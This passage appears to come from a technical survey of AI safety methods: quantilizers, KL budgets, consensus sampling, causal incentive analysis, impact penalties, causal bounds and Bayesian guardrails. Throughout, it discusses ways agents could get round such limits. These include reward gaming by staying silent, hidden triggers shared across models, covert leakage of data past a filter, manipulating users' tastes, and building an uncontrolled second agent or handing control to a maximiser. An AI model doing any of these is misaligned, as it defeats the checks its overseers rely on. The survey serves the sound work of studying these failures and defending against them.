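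The commenter suggested instead letting the new system choose only among the safe model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%. This would exclude any harmful action among the least likely 2%. But if the safe model spreads its probability evenly over 100 actions, 98 of them are permitted. One of those could be harmful, and the new system could choose it every time.

A KL budget allows slightly better performance for the same divergence. Suppose scores under the trusted model follow a normal distribution. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ diverges from the trusted model by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats and raises the average score by 2.67 standard deviations. A system with a KL budget of 4.6 nats can raise it by $\sqrt{2 \times 4.6} \approx 3.03$. But that budget would also let the one-in-a-million event happen 38% of the time, so a limit on ratios is much better when rare catastrophes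 are the concern.

Limiting the total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability, would protect even less against catastrophes. With a limit of 5 percentage points, an event with zero probability under the trusted model could happen 5% of the time. A finite KL budget would keep that event impossible.

### What happens over many steps

A ratio limit on each step multiplies over a sequence of steps. If a quantilizer acts $n$ times, a sequence of actions can become up to

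$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^n$$

times likelier. Suppose the human trader sells some shares on half of all occasions, at random, and that selling 20 times in a row would crash the market. The human would do this about once in a million sequences of 20. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ can choose to sell every time, since selling is always within the half of the distribution it may use. It crashes the market with certainty, though no single choice was unusual. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

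Developers can solve this problem by treating the whole sequence as one action and quantilizing over complete plans. The crash then becomes at most twice as likely, however many trades the plan contains. But the developers need to know how likely the human would be to follow each complete plan, and they have to fix the length of the sequence in advance.

KL divergences add up over steps, so a small allowance per token can become a large one over a long text. At 0.05 nats per token, a system accumulates 13.8 nats after about 277 tokens. This is enough to make a one-in-a-million text certain, since $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$. A fixed budget for the whole interaction avoids the problem. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* suggests that a system that exhausts its budget could continue as the trusted model would.

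### How good the trusted model has to be

A limit on ratios is only as good as the trusted model. If that model causes a disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could cause one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their expected error. It also describes the risk that lowering $q$ may keep improving performance until the system suddenly fails.

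The limit also restricts useful actions. If a human would have a good idea once in 1,000 attempts, developers need a $q$ of about 0.001 to make it the system's usual choice, which also lets every harm become up to 1,000 times more likely. This is acceptable if the harms are far rarer than the good ideas, but not if the good ideas are very unusual, as they might be for a system meant to surpass human experts.

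A KL budget has a similar drawback. In a small experiment in *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, the highest achievable reward stayed well below the powerful model's because the trusted model confidently predicted tokens that earned little reward. Replacing the trusted model with an untrained network brought the achievable reward close to the maximum, but only because the untrained network ruled out less, and it was no safer.

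*Embedded Agency* raises the further problem that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its limit when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. This works for a single decision, because handing over control is at most $1/q$ times as likely as under that distribution. But if the handover can happen through many small, ordinary-looking steps, the compounding described above applies.

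### When the trusted model is an imitation

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, they often add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. The reference model is usually a predictor trained on human text, so it only imitates the people the developers might trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can stay close to this imitation and still behave differently from those people.

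Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because its data don't rule it out. A system that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes that action.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is severe in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the person's past actions, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. One such program behaves like the person until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises reward. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the imitator assigns this program a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$, which the past data can't lower. A system can therefore switch to maximising reward, and continue indefinitely,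 while diverging from the imitator by about $\Delta$ bits in total.

More data barely helps, because the complexity of describing the simplest unprecedented event grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run, so it gives reason for concern about real systems but doesn't prove anything about them.

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral playing the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to Mixtral for each 256-token conversation.

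With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used most of those nats at the start, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. The student's empty replies each earned a neutral reward of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the original Mixtral to be the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

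A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. When they made the conversations longer without raising the budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a lower average divergence per token had not made the behaviour more normal. The theorem's policies are simple because they maximise reward. The silence was simple for a different reason, so the experiment supports only part of the argument.

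They propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of well-supported hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strange action | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the truth is among these hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability. Any system within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same budget of the person. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. Using a pessimistic imitator repairs the theorem, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute one, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They are also reluctant to substitute a small group of models where catastrophe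 is possible, because the group might miss an important hypothesis.

### Consensus sampling

What if developers have several models and believe that most are safe, but don't know which? Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method for combining $k$ models when at least $s$ of them are safe:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
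2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If the output isn't accepted, try again. After $R$ failures, give no answer.

Suppose two models are nearly safe and a third always produces an unsafe output. With $s = 2$, the method works like this:

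| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer A | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.1995 | 60% |
| Safe answer B | 0.399 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.1995 | 60% |
| Unsafe answer | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Picking a model at random would give the unsafe answer 33% of the time. With $R = 4$, consensus sampling gives it 0.2% of the time and gives no answer 13% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, which here is 0.4%. Like the quantilizer's limit, this holds for every set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe".

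The method also limits how much information unsafe models can leak. Kalai and colleagues show that its results are the same as if the safe models wrote $R$ candidate answers and the unsafe models could influence only which one, if any, was used. That is a menu of $R + 1$ options, so an unsafe model can transmit at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 2.3 bits when $R = 4$. Unlike in the two-drug menu, every answer in this one comes from a safe model.

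A test of consensus sampling used an image generator and 30 prompts. One of three sources hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in pictures that looked normal. Consensus sampling never returned one of these pictures, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% at $R = 1$ to zero at $R = 4$. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources used the same model and so gave each picture the same probability.

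Separately developed models may agree much less, especially on long texts. Even two safe models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text. If the method accepts an output with probability $Z$ in each round, the probability that it has returned no answer after $R$ rounds is $(1 - Z)^R$. At $Z = 0.1$, keeping this below 10% requires $R = 22$, which raises the risk bound to 22 times the risk of the safest models. The method works better for short answers with few alternatives, such as yes or no.

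*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always gives an answer and tries to identify unsafe models as it runs. Kalai and colleagues show that a rule which always answers can't guarantee a multiple of less than $1/Z$ from the output probabilities alone, so the bound is too weak to be useful when the models barely agree. A variant can improve on this only with further information or assumptions about which models are safe.

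Having several models doesn't help if they share a fault. An attacker using a hidden trigger to defeat the guarantee would have to plant the same trigger in more than $k - s$ of the models. But some prompts that make one language model misbehave also work on many others, so all the models may assign high probability to the same unsafe answer. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so the leakage bound grows with each prompt. With $R = 4$, it exceeds the 67 bits of the hidden card number after 29 prompts.

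## Can an agent be kept from using certain routes of influence?

Quantilizers and caps on channel capacity restrict everything a system does, but developers often object to only one of the ways it gets results. A recommender system, which chooses the posts that people see on a website, can raise clicks by finding posts that match a user's tastes or by changing those tastes. Both routes start from the same posts, so developers need a causal model of what happens afterwards to tell the routes apart.

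### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent such situations with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of structural causal models with three kinds of node:

- **Decision nodes** are variables that the agent sets, such as which posts to show.
- **Utility nodes** are quantities that the agent tries to maximise, such as clicks.
- **Chance nodes** are everything else, such as the user's tastes.

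An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can observe that variable before it chooses. In a simplified version of their recommender example, the posts affect clicks by two routes:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{later tastes} \to \text{clicks}$$

Suppose a user who likes gardening clicks on 60% of gardening posts and 30% of political ones. A month of political posts would change the user's tastes and raise the click rate on political posts to 80%. If the recommender chooses one kind of post for the whole month, and its utility is the click rate at the end of the month, its best choice is political posts.

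### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its utility depends on how its decision affects $X$. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \ne \mathbb{E}[U]$$

given what the agent observes. The right side is the expected utility of the optimal policy. The left side is the expected utility of the same policy when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$.

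In the example, the optimal decision is to show political posts, which gives a click rate of 80%. If the user saw those posts but had the tastes that a month of gardening posts would have produced, the rate would be 30%. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's later tastes. Everitt and colleagues identify the difference between the two rates as a natural indirect effect, and the calculation has the same form as activation patching.

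An incentive to control a variable can be an incentive to keep it unchanged. Suppose users with political tastes clicked on only 50% of political posts and 20% of gardening posts. The recommender's best choice would then be to show gardening posts, with a click rate of 60%. Giving the user political tastes would lower that rate to 20%, so the recommender's incentive to control the user's tastes would be an incentive to keep them as they are.

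Developers rarely know such numbers, but they can look for incentives using only the arrows. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

$$\text{decision} \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to \text{utility}$$

This test is sound, meaning that if there is no such path, the incentive is absent whatever click rates or other functions we attach to the diagram. It is also complete, meaning that if there is such a path, at least one choice of functions produces the incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves a similar pair of results for response incentives, which exist when every optimal policy reacts to a variable. Developers might want an agent to have a response incentive on its shutdown button.

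A missing path therefore guarantees that there is no incentive, but a path shows only that there could be one. For example, if the user clicked on 60% of gardening posts and 80% of political ones whatever their tastes, the agent would have no incentive to influence those tastes, even though the diagram could still contain the path through them.

The guarantee doesn't cover side effects. Suppose political posts keep the user awake, and lack of sleep doesn't affect clicks. The recommender has no incentive to control the user's sleep, but its best policy still keeps the user awake.

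Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to change tastes by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The user's later tastes then have no effect on the utility, so the path through them disappears. In the example, the model predicts a 60% chance of a click for gardening and 30% for politics, so the recommender chooses gardening. But the model must predict what the original user would click on. If it learned from people who had already seen a month of political posts, it would predict 80% for politics, and the recommender would change tastes again.

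### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this redesign into a general method. It is meant for variables they call delicate, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their examples include political beliefs, the market price of an asset and the machinery that computes an agent's own reward. The method has four steps:

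1. Choose the delicate variable $Z$, such as the user's later tastes.
2. Choose a default action $\bar{a}$ and estimate $Z_{\bar{a}}$, the value that $Z$ would have after it.
3. Score each possible action $a$ by the utility it would bring if $Z$ stayed at $Z_{\bar{a}}$ while everything else responded to $a$ as usual.
4. Train the agent to maximise this score, $U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$, instead of the ordinary utility $U(a, Z_a)$.

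Developers can estimate the default value by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, using a rule for how tastes normally drift, or freezing tastes at their present value, as with the separately trained click model. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, since that would restore the path of influence.

The recommender might also have a third option, political posts about gardening. These appeal to gardeners but change their tastes as much as other political posts do.

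| Posts | Tastes afterwards | Actual click rate | Click rate with tastes held at gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 60% | 60% |
| Politics | Politics | 80% | 30% |
| Politics of gardening | Politics | 70% | 65% |

Ordinary training leads the recommender to favour posts about politics. The path-specific objective leads it to favour posts about the politics of gardening, because these get the most clicks from someone with the user's original tastes. The user's tastes still change, and the new objective neither rewards nor penalises that change.

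Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who clicked visited more often. Neural networks learned to make recommendations, and the best-scoring networks periodically replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks that made their users more predictable.

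When the experimenters computed these scores with tastes held at default values, tastes drifted less and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. All three ways of setting the default worked about equally well and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted, however; even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

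The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The paper suggests that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions, but it offers no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short way. Taking the long way earns a reward of 1. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short way earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person stayed in the way, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short way.

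When the experimenters made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took advantage of this, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think that adapting to changed circumstances is often what we want. But the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid such accidents.

The scores can also be hard to estimate, because experiments alone cannot determine these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Nobody can give a user the tastes they would have had after seeing different posts, so developers need a simulation of users or further assumptions about them.

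### Penalties for impact

An impact penalty counts changes to the world against the agent, even if the agent gains nothing from them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the utility

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the reward for the task, $R$ measures the agent's impact and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. In the recommender example, suppose changing the user's tastes costs a fixed number of percentage points. Any penalty above 20 points makes gardening posts the best choice, which prevents the side effect that the path-specific objective allowed. A smaller penalty leaves politics as the best choice.

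One of their measures of impact compares the world in which someone turned the system on, $X$, with the world in which nobody did, $\neg X$:

$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Here $V_w$ lists the values of millions or billions of variables in a possible world $w$, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that a system could not gain great power without changing some of them.

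Choosing the weight is hard. Developers could start with a very large $\mu$, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe weight, because news that the system had done anything could affect economic policy or the development of AI. They suggest exempting the content of the system's message from the penalty, but then the penalty doesn't make the message safe.

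*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the weight while a language-model agent runs, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones. This requires that people can observe the outcomes and survive the bad ones.

Later measures look at what the agent could still do after an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, average the loss of access to every possible state $s$:

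$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\left(R(s_t'; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

Here $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, $s_t$ is the current state, and $s_t'$ is the baseline state used to measure the agent's effects. For example, if a room contains two intact vases, the agent can reach four states, since each vase can be left intact or broken. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

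Attainable utility measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of other goals, rather than its ability to reach different states. It usually counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in small simulated worlds avoided side effects even when the experimenters chose the other goals at random.

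An impact measure can't treat all physical changes alike. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth, which changes the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Someone has to decide which changes matter, as with choosing the delicate variable for a path-specific objective.

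### The choice of baseline

A penalty for change needs a baseline to compare the world with, and two obvious choices create bad incentives.

**The starting state.** If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Suppose our user becomes a parent and loses interest in gardening. The recommender could reduce its penalty by drawing them back to gardening. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A causal influence diagram shows why it happens. The penalty is part of the utility and depends on tastes, so it creates a new path from posts through tastes to utility. That path may give the recommender an incentive to control tastes.

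One baseline is **inaction from the start**, the world as it would be had the agent never acted. Under this baseline, the agent isn't penalized for changes with other causes. But suppose a recommender gets clicks by showing someone a post that introduces them to gardening. It is then penalized every day for the difference from the world in which that person never took up gardening, so it has a reason to put them off the hobby. Undoing its own effect in this way is called offsetting.

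Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. They tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal with or without knocking the sushi off. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The table shows how agents behaved under a relative reachability penalty that also counted how long it takes to reach each state.

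| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Removed it from the belt | Rescued it |
| Inaction from the start | Left it alone | Rescued it, then put it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Left it alone | Rescued it |

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase has not broken yet, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The correction compares two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips that action and does nothing from then on.

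Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes and spills its passenger's coffee, so the penalty would not count coffee that the car spills while driving. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the car's actions with following the road instead, but acknowledge that such a default is hard to define for every task.

Some offsetting is desirable. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an undesirable case, in which a system cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate at its previous level. Distinguishing desirable from undesirable offsetting seems to require judging which consequences are good. Impact penalties were attractive mainly because they might avoid such judgements, so this objection seems more serious than the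 technical problems with baselines.

Penalties can also fail when there are several agents. Suppose each of two systems would take over the whole task if the other did nothing. Each can then calculate that its own work makes almost no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar effect deliberately. They imagine two systems that each compute one coordinate for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off and that the laser will therefore miss, so its own answer counts as low impact.

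An agent might also get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent that it doesn't control. Naiff and Goel report that this can defeat penalties for gaining abilities but not penalties for losing them.

### A correct diagram and an agent that follows its objective

Path-specific objectives and the path test depend on the diagram being accurate. Developers know some of the arrows because they choose what the agent observes and what they reward. But they don't choose how people's tastes respond to posts, and if they leave out an arrow, the test can miss an incentive. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in a diagram, and that the arrows don't show which of two incentives is stronger.

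The results also apply to agents that optimise the stated objective, but a trained network may do this imperfectly or may have learned to pursue something else. If developers first train a recommender on ordinary clicks and then switch to a path-specific objective, the recommender may keep showing political posts until the new training changes this behaviour. The diagram shows only the new incentive, so developers would have to test the network to find the old behaviour.

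Developers can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct diagram if they apply the path test to the wrong agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) examines actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. In these systems, an actor chooses the action that a critic rates most highly, while the critic learns to predict the real reward. If our recommender worked this way, one component would choose posts to maximise predicted clicks, and another would learn to predict real clicks.

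The path test finds no incentive for either component to change tastes. The actor's utility is the prediction, which depends on the posts but not on later tastes, and the critic's predictions don't directly affect tastes. But once the critic learns that political posts end up with a click rate of 80%, the actor will choose them, and the whole system will change tastes as if it were optimizing for clicks.

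Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to resolve this puzzle. They prove that, for a system that makes one decision, a simpler model with a single agent maximising the real reward correctly predicts how the pair responds to interventions. Applying the path test to this simpler model reveals the incentive. The result also shows why the separately trained click model must not keep learning from users whose tastes the recommender has changed, since that would turn it into a critic.

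Not every group acts like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this method reduced the prediction error by 89% when countries used the median vote, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

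They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot form a new agent if each member would keep the same policy no matter how the rest of the system changed. The actor doesn't meet this requirement, because it changes its choices whenever the critic changes its ratings.

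## What can be bounded when the true causal model is unknown?

The path test and path-specific objectives from the previous section both require a correct causal influence diagram. Developers who don't have one can still use records of what happened to rule out some values of an effect. The effect is partially identified when more than one value still fits the data, and the remaining values often form an interval.

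### The Manski bound

Suppose a recommender lets users decide whether to see political posts. Let $X = 1$ if a user sees them and $Y = 1$ if the user has political tastes a month later. The records show

$$P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.3, \quad P(X=1, Y=0) = 0.1, \quad P(X=0) = 0.6$$

Of the users who saw the posts, 75% ended up with political tastes. But these users chose to see the posts and may already have been growing more political, so the figure could be different if the recommender showed them to everyone.

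The records give the outcome with the posts for the 40% who saw them. For the other 60%, nobody knows what the posts would have done. At one extreme none of them would have ended up with political tastes, and at the other all of them would:

$$0.3 \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) \;\le\; 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9$$

*Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) credits these bounds to Charles Manski and James Robins, and notes that they hold for any causal structure. The interval's width is $P(X=0)$, the share of people whose outcome with the posts is missing. Records of a billion more users would let us estimate the two ends more precisely but wouldn't narrow the interval.

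The effect of the posts also depends on how many users would have political tastes without them. Suppose 12% of all users did not see the posts but have political tastes. By the same reasoning, between 12% and 52% of users would have political tastes if nobody saw the posts. The effect of the posts therefore lies between 0.30 − 0.52 = −0.22 and 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78. For a yes-or-no outcome, this interval always has a width of 1 and contains zero. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that such bounds are often of little practical interest for this reason. They still give an upper limit on the influence of the posts, but a limit of 78 percentage points is weak.

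### Assumptions and experiments that narrow the interval

Suppose the developers assume that the posts never make anyone less political. The 12% who have political tastes without the posts would then have them with the posts too, so the lower end of the first interval rises from 0.30 to 0.42. The upper end stays at 0.90. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) makes the corresponding assumption about job training and finds that between 55.7% and 85.7% of people would have work if everyone were trained.

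An experiment can help even if people don't fully comply with it. Suppose the developers switch political posts on by default for a random group of users, and 80% of the group leave them on. If 50% of the group see the posts and end up with political tastes, the effect of seeing the posts is unknown only for the 20% who switched them off, so the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.7. This requires the default setting to affect tastes only through the posts. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) adds the assumption that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, and cites a 1997 proof by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl that the bounds are then sharp. A bound is sharp if some causal model that fits the data and the assumptions reaches it, so narrowing the interval requires more data or more assumptions. If nobody could switch the posts off, the interval would shrink to a single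 value.

Balke and Pearl also showed how to calculate such bounds by sorting people into types. Let $q_{x,ab}$ be the share of people with $X = x$ whose outcome would be $a$ without the posts and $b$ with them. There are eight types, and the quantity we want is

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = q_{0,01} + q_{0,11} + q_{1,01} + q_{1,11}$$

The records fix the sum of the last two terms at 0.3, but the sum of the first two can be anything from 0 to 0.6. Linear programming can find the smallest and largest totals. Assumptions can be added as constraints. For example, assuming that the posts never make anyone less political sets $q_{0,10}$ and $q_{1,10}$ to zero.

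Exact bounds are much harder to compute with more variables, because the number of types grows exponentially and the equations can contain products of unknowns. For diagrams in which each group of confounded variables has at most two hidden causes, Bellot works out exactly when a single linear program is enough.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply the same reasoning to an AI agent. The unknown causal model is now the one that guides the agent's choices, and the aim is to predict what the agent will do in a situation that nobody has tested. They assume that

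- the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model;
- the agent is competent in its training environment, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there;
- observers can see the outcomes of every decision, including the utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

The first assumption concerns behaviour only. The agent doesn't need to contain anything that looks like a causal model.

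The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. A blood-pressure variable $Z$ is 1 for 40% of the patients in training. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that always sets $Z$ to 1. In training, 40% of patients given treatment 1 both had $Z = 1$ and did well, compared with 20% of those given treatment 0.

For each treatment $d$, the data say nothing about how the 60% of patients with $Z = 0$ would have done with $Z = 1$. The Manski bound therefore applies:

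$$P_d(Z=1, Y=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid do(d, Z=1)) \;\le\; P_d(Z=1, Y=1) + P_d(Z=0)$$

The AI's model could give treatment 1 a success rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, and treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the AI might prefer either. Bellot and colleagues write down two models that agree on everything observable in training but lead to opposite choices:

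| | Treatment 0 with $Z$ set to 1 | Treatment 1 with $Z$ set to 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Observers can rule out a decision only if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some alternative. This is more likely when the new situation was already common in training. Suppose $Z$ had been 1 for 90% of patients, and the share of patients who both had $Z = 1$ and did well had been 80% for treatment 1 and 30% for treatment 0. The success rate would then be at least 80% for treatment 1 and at most 40% for treatment 0, so a competent AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever their condition fails to rule out a decision, there are models that fit the training data under which the agent would choose it over the alternative.

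Somewhat weaker assumptions still give bounds, but wider ones. The table shows the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other in the original example.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully competent AI | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's predictions in training may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the real measure is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
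| AI's measure of health may have nothing to do with the real one | −1 | −1 |

The last row matters most for safety, because developers who worry about an agent's goals often doubt that it pursues the utility they measure. If they can assume nothing about how its real goal relates to that utility, they can't use these results to bound its future choices from its past behaviour.

### When behaviour is uninformative

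Likewise, if the agent learns that some part of the environment will change but not how, any advantage between −1 and 1 is possible, whatever the training data. Knowing the new distribution of the variable that changes narrows this range a little. If the AI moves to an older population in which, for unknown reasons, $Z$ is 1 for 90% of patients, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is −0.55.

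An agent's behaviour also can't establish whether its decisions are fair according to its own model. Bellot and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair to a group if its members would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. If 70% of a group do well, the proportion who would have done well in the other group minus the proportion who actually did could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This interval always includes zero and has a width of 1, because nobody observes how a person would have done as a member of the other group.

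Harm is easier to bound. Bellot and colleagues define the harm of treatment 1 as the share of patients who would do well with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1. The formula in their theorem can't be right as printed, since it gives a harm of 100% when both treatments always work. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates, the standard bounds are

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{harm} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

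In training, 40% of patients did well with treatment 0 and 60% did well with treatment 1, so treatment 1 could harm between 0% and 40% of patients.

### What looking inside the agent could add

The two models of the medical AI differ only in what would happen to patients if something changed their blood pressure. Observing the AI in training can't show which model is right, but evidence about its internal model might. Suppose researchers found that the internal model has no hidden factor affecting both blood pressure and recovery. Patients with $Z = 1$ would then be representative of all patients, according to that model. The AI's predicted success rates would be 0.4/0.4 = 100% for treatment 1 and 0.2/0.4 = 50% for treatment 0, so it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that no such factor remains once some third variable is known, also narrows the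 bounds.

They don't say how to get this evidence from a trained network. One could try an interchange intervention on the activations that seem to represent blood pressure and see which treatment the agent picks, but a parasite feature could make the result misleading. A misleading result would be worse than none, because a false claim about the agent's internals would replace a wide but correct interval with a narrow one that might not contain the truth.

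### A cautious hypothesis that the data still allow

The Manski bound allows every causal model that fits the data, however implausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead weights hypotheses about the world by how plausible they are. It proposes a guardrail, a program that checks each action before an agent takes it and rejects those too likely to cause harm.

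The guardrail starts with a set of hypotheses, which they call theories, and a prior probability for each. It updates these by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, which gives each theory a posterior probability. Each theory also predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Suppose an agent proposes giving a patient two drugs together, and the guardrail rejects anything with a harm probability above 5%:

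| Theory | Posterior probability | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs don't interact | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| They interact mildly | 0.25 | 2% | 0.005 |
| They interact dangerously | 0.05 | 60% | 0.030 |

The products sum to an average harm probability of 4.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules.

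Under the **largest-product** rule, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability. Here that theory is the dangerous interaction, so the guardrail uses 60% and rejects the action.

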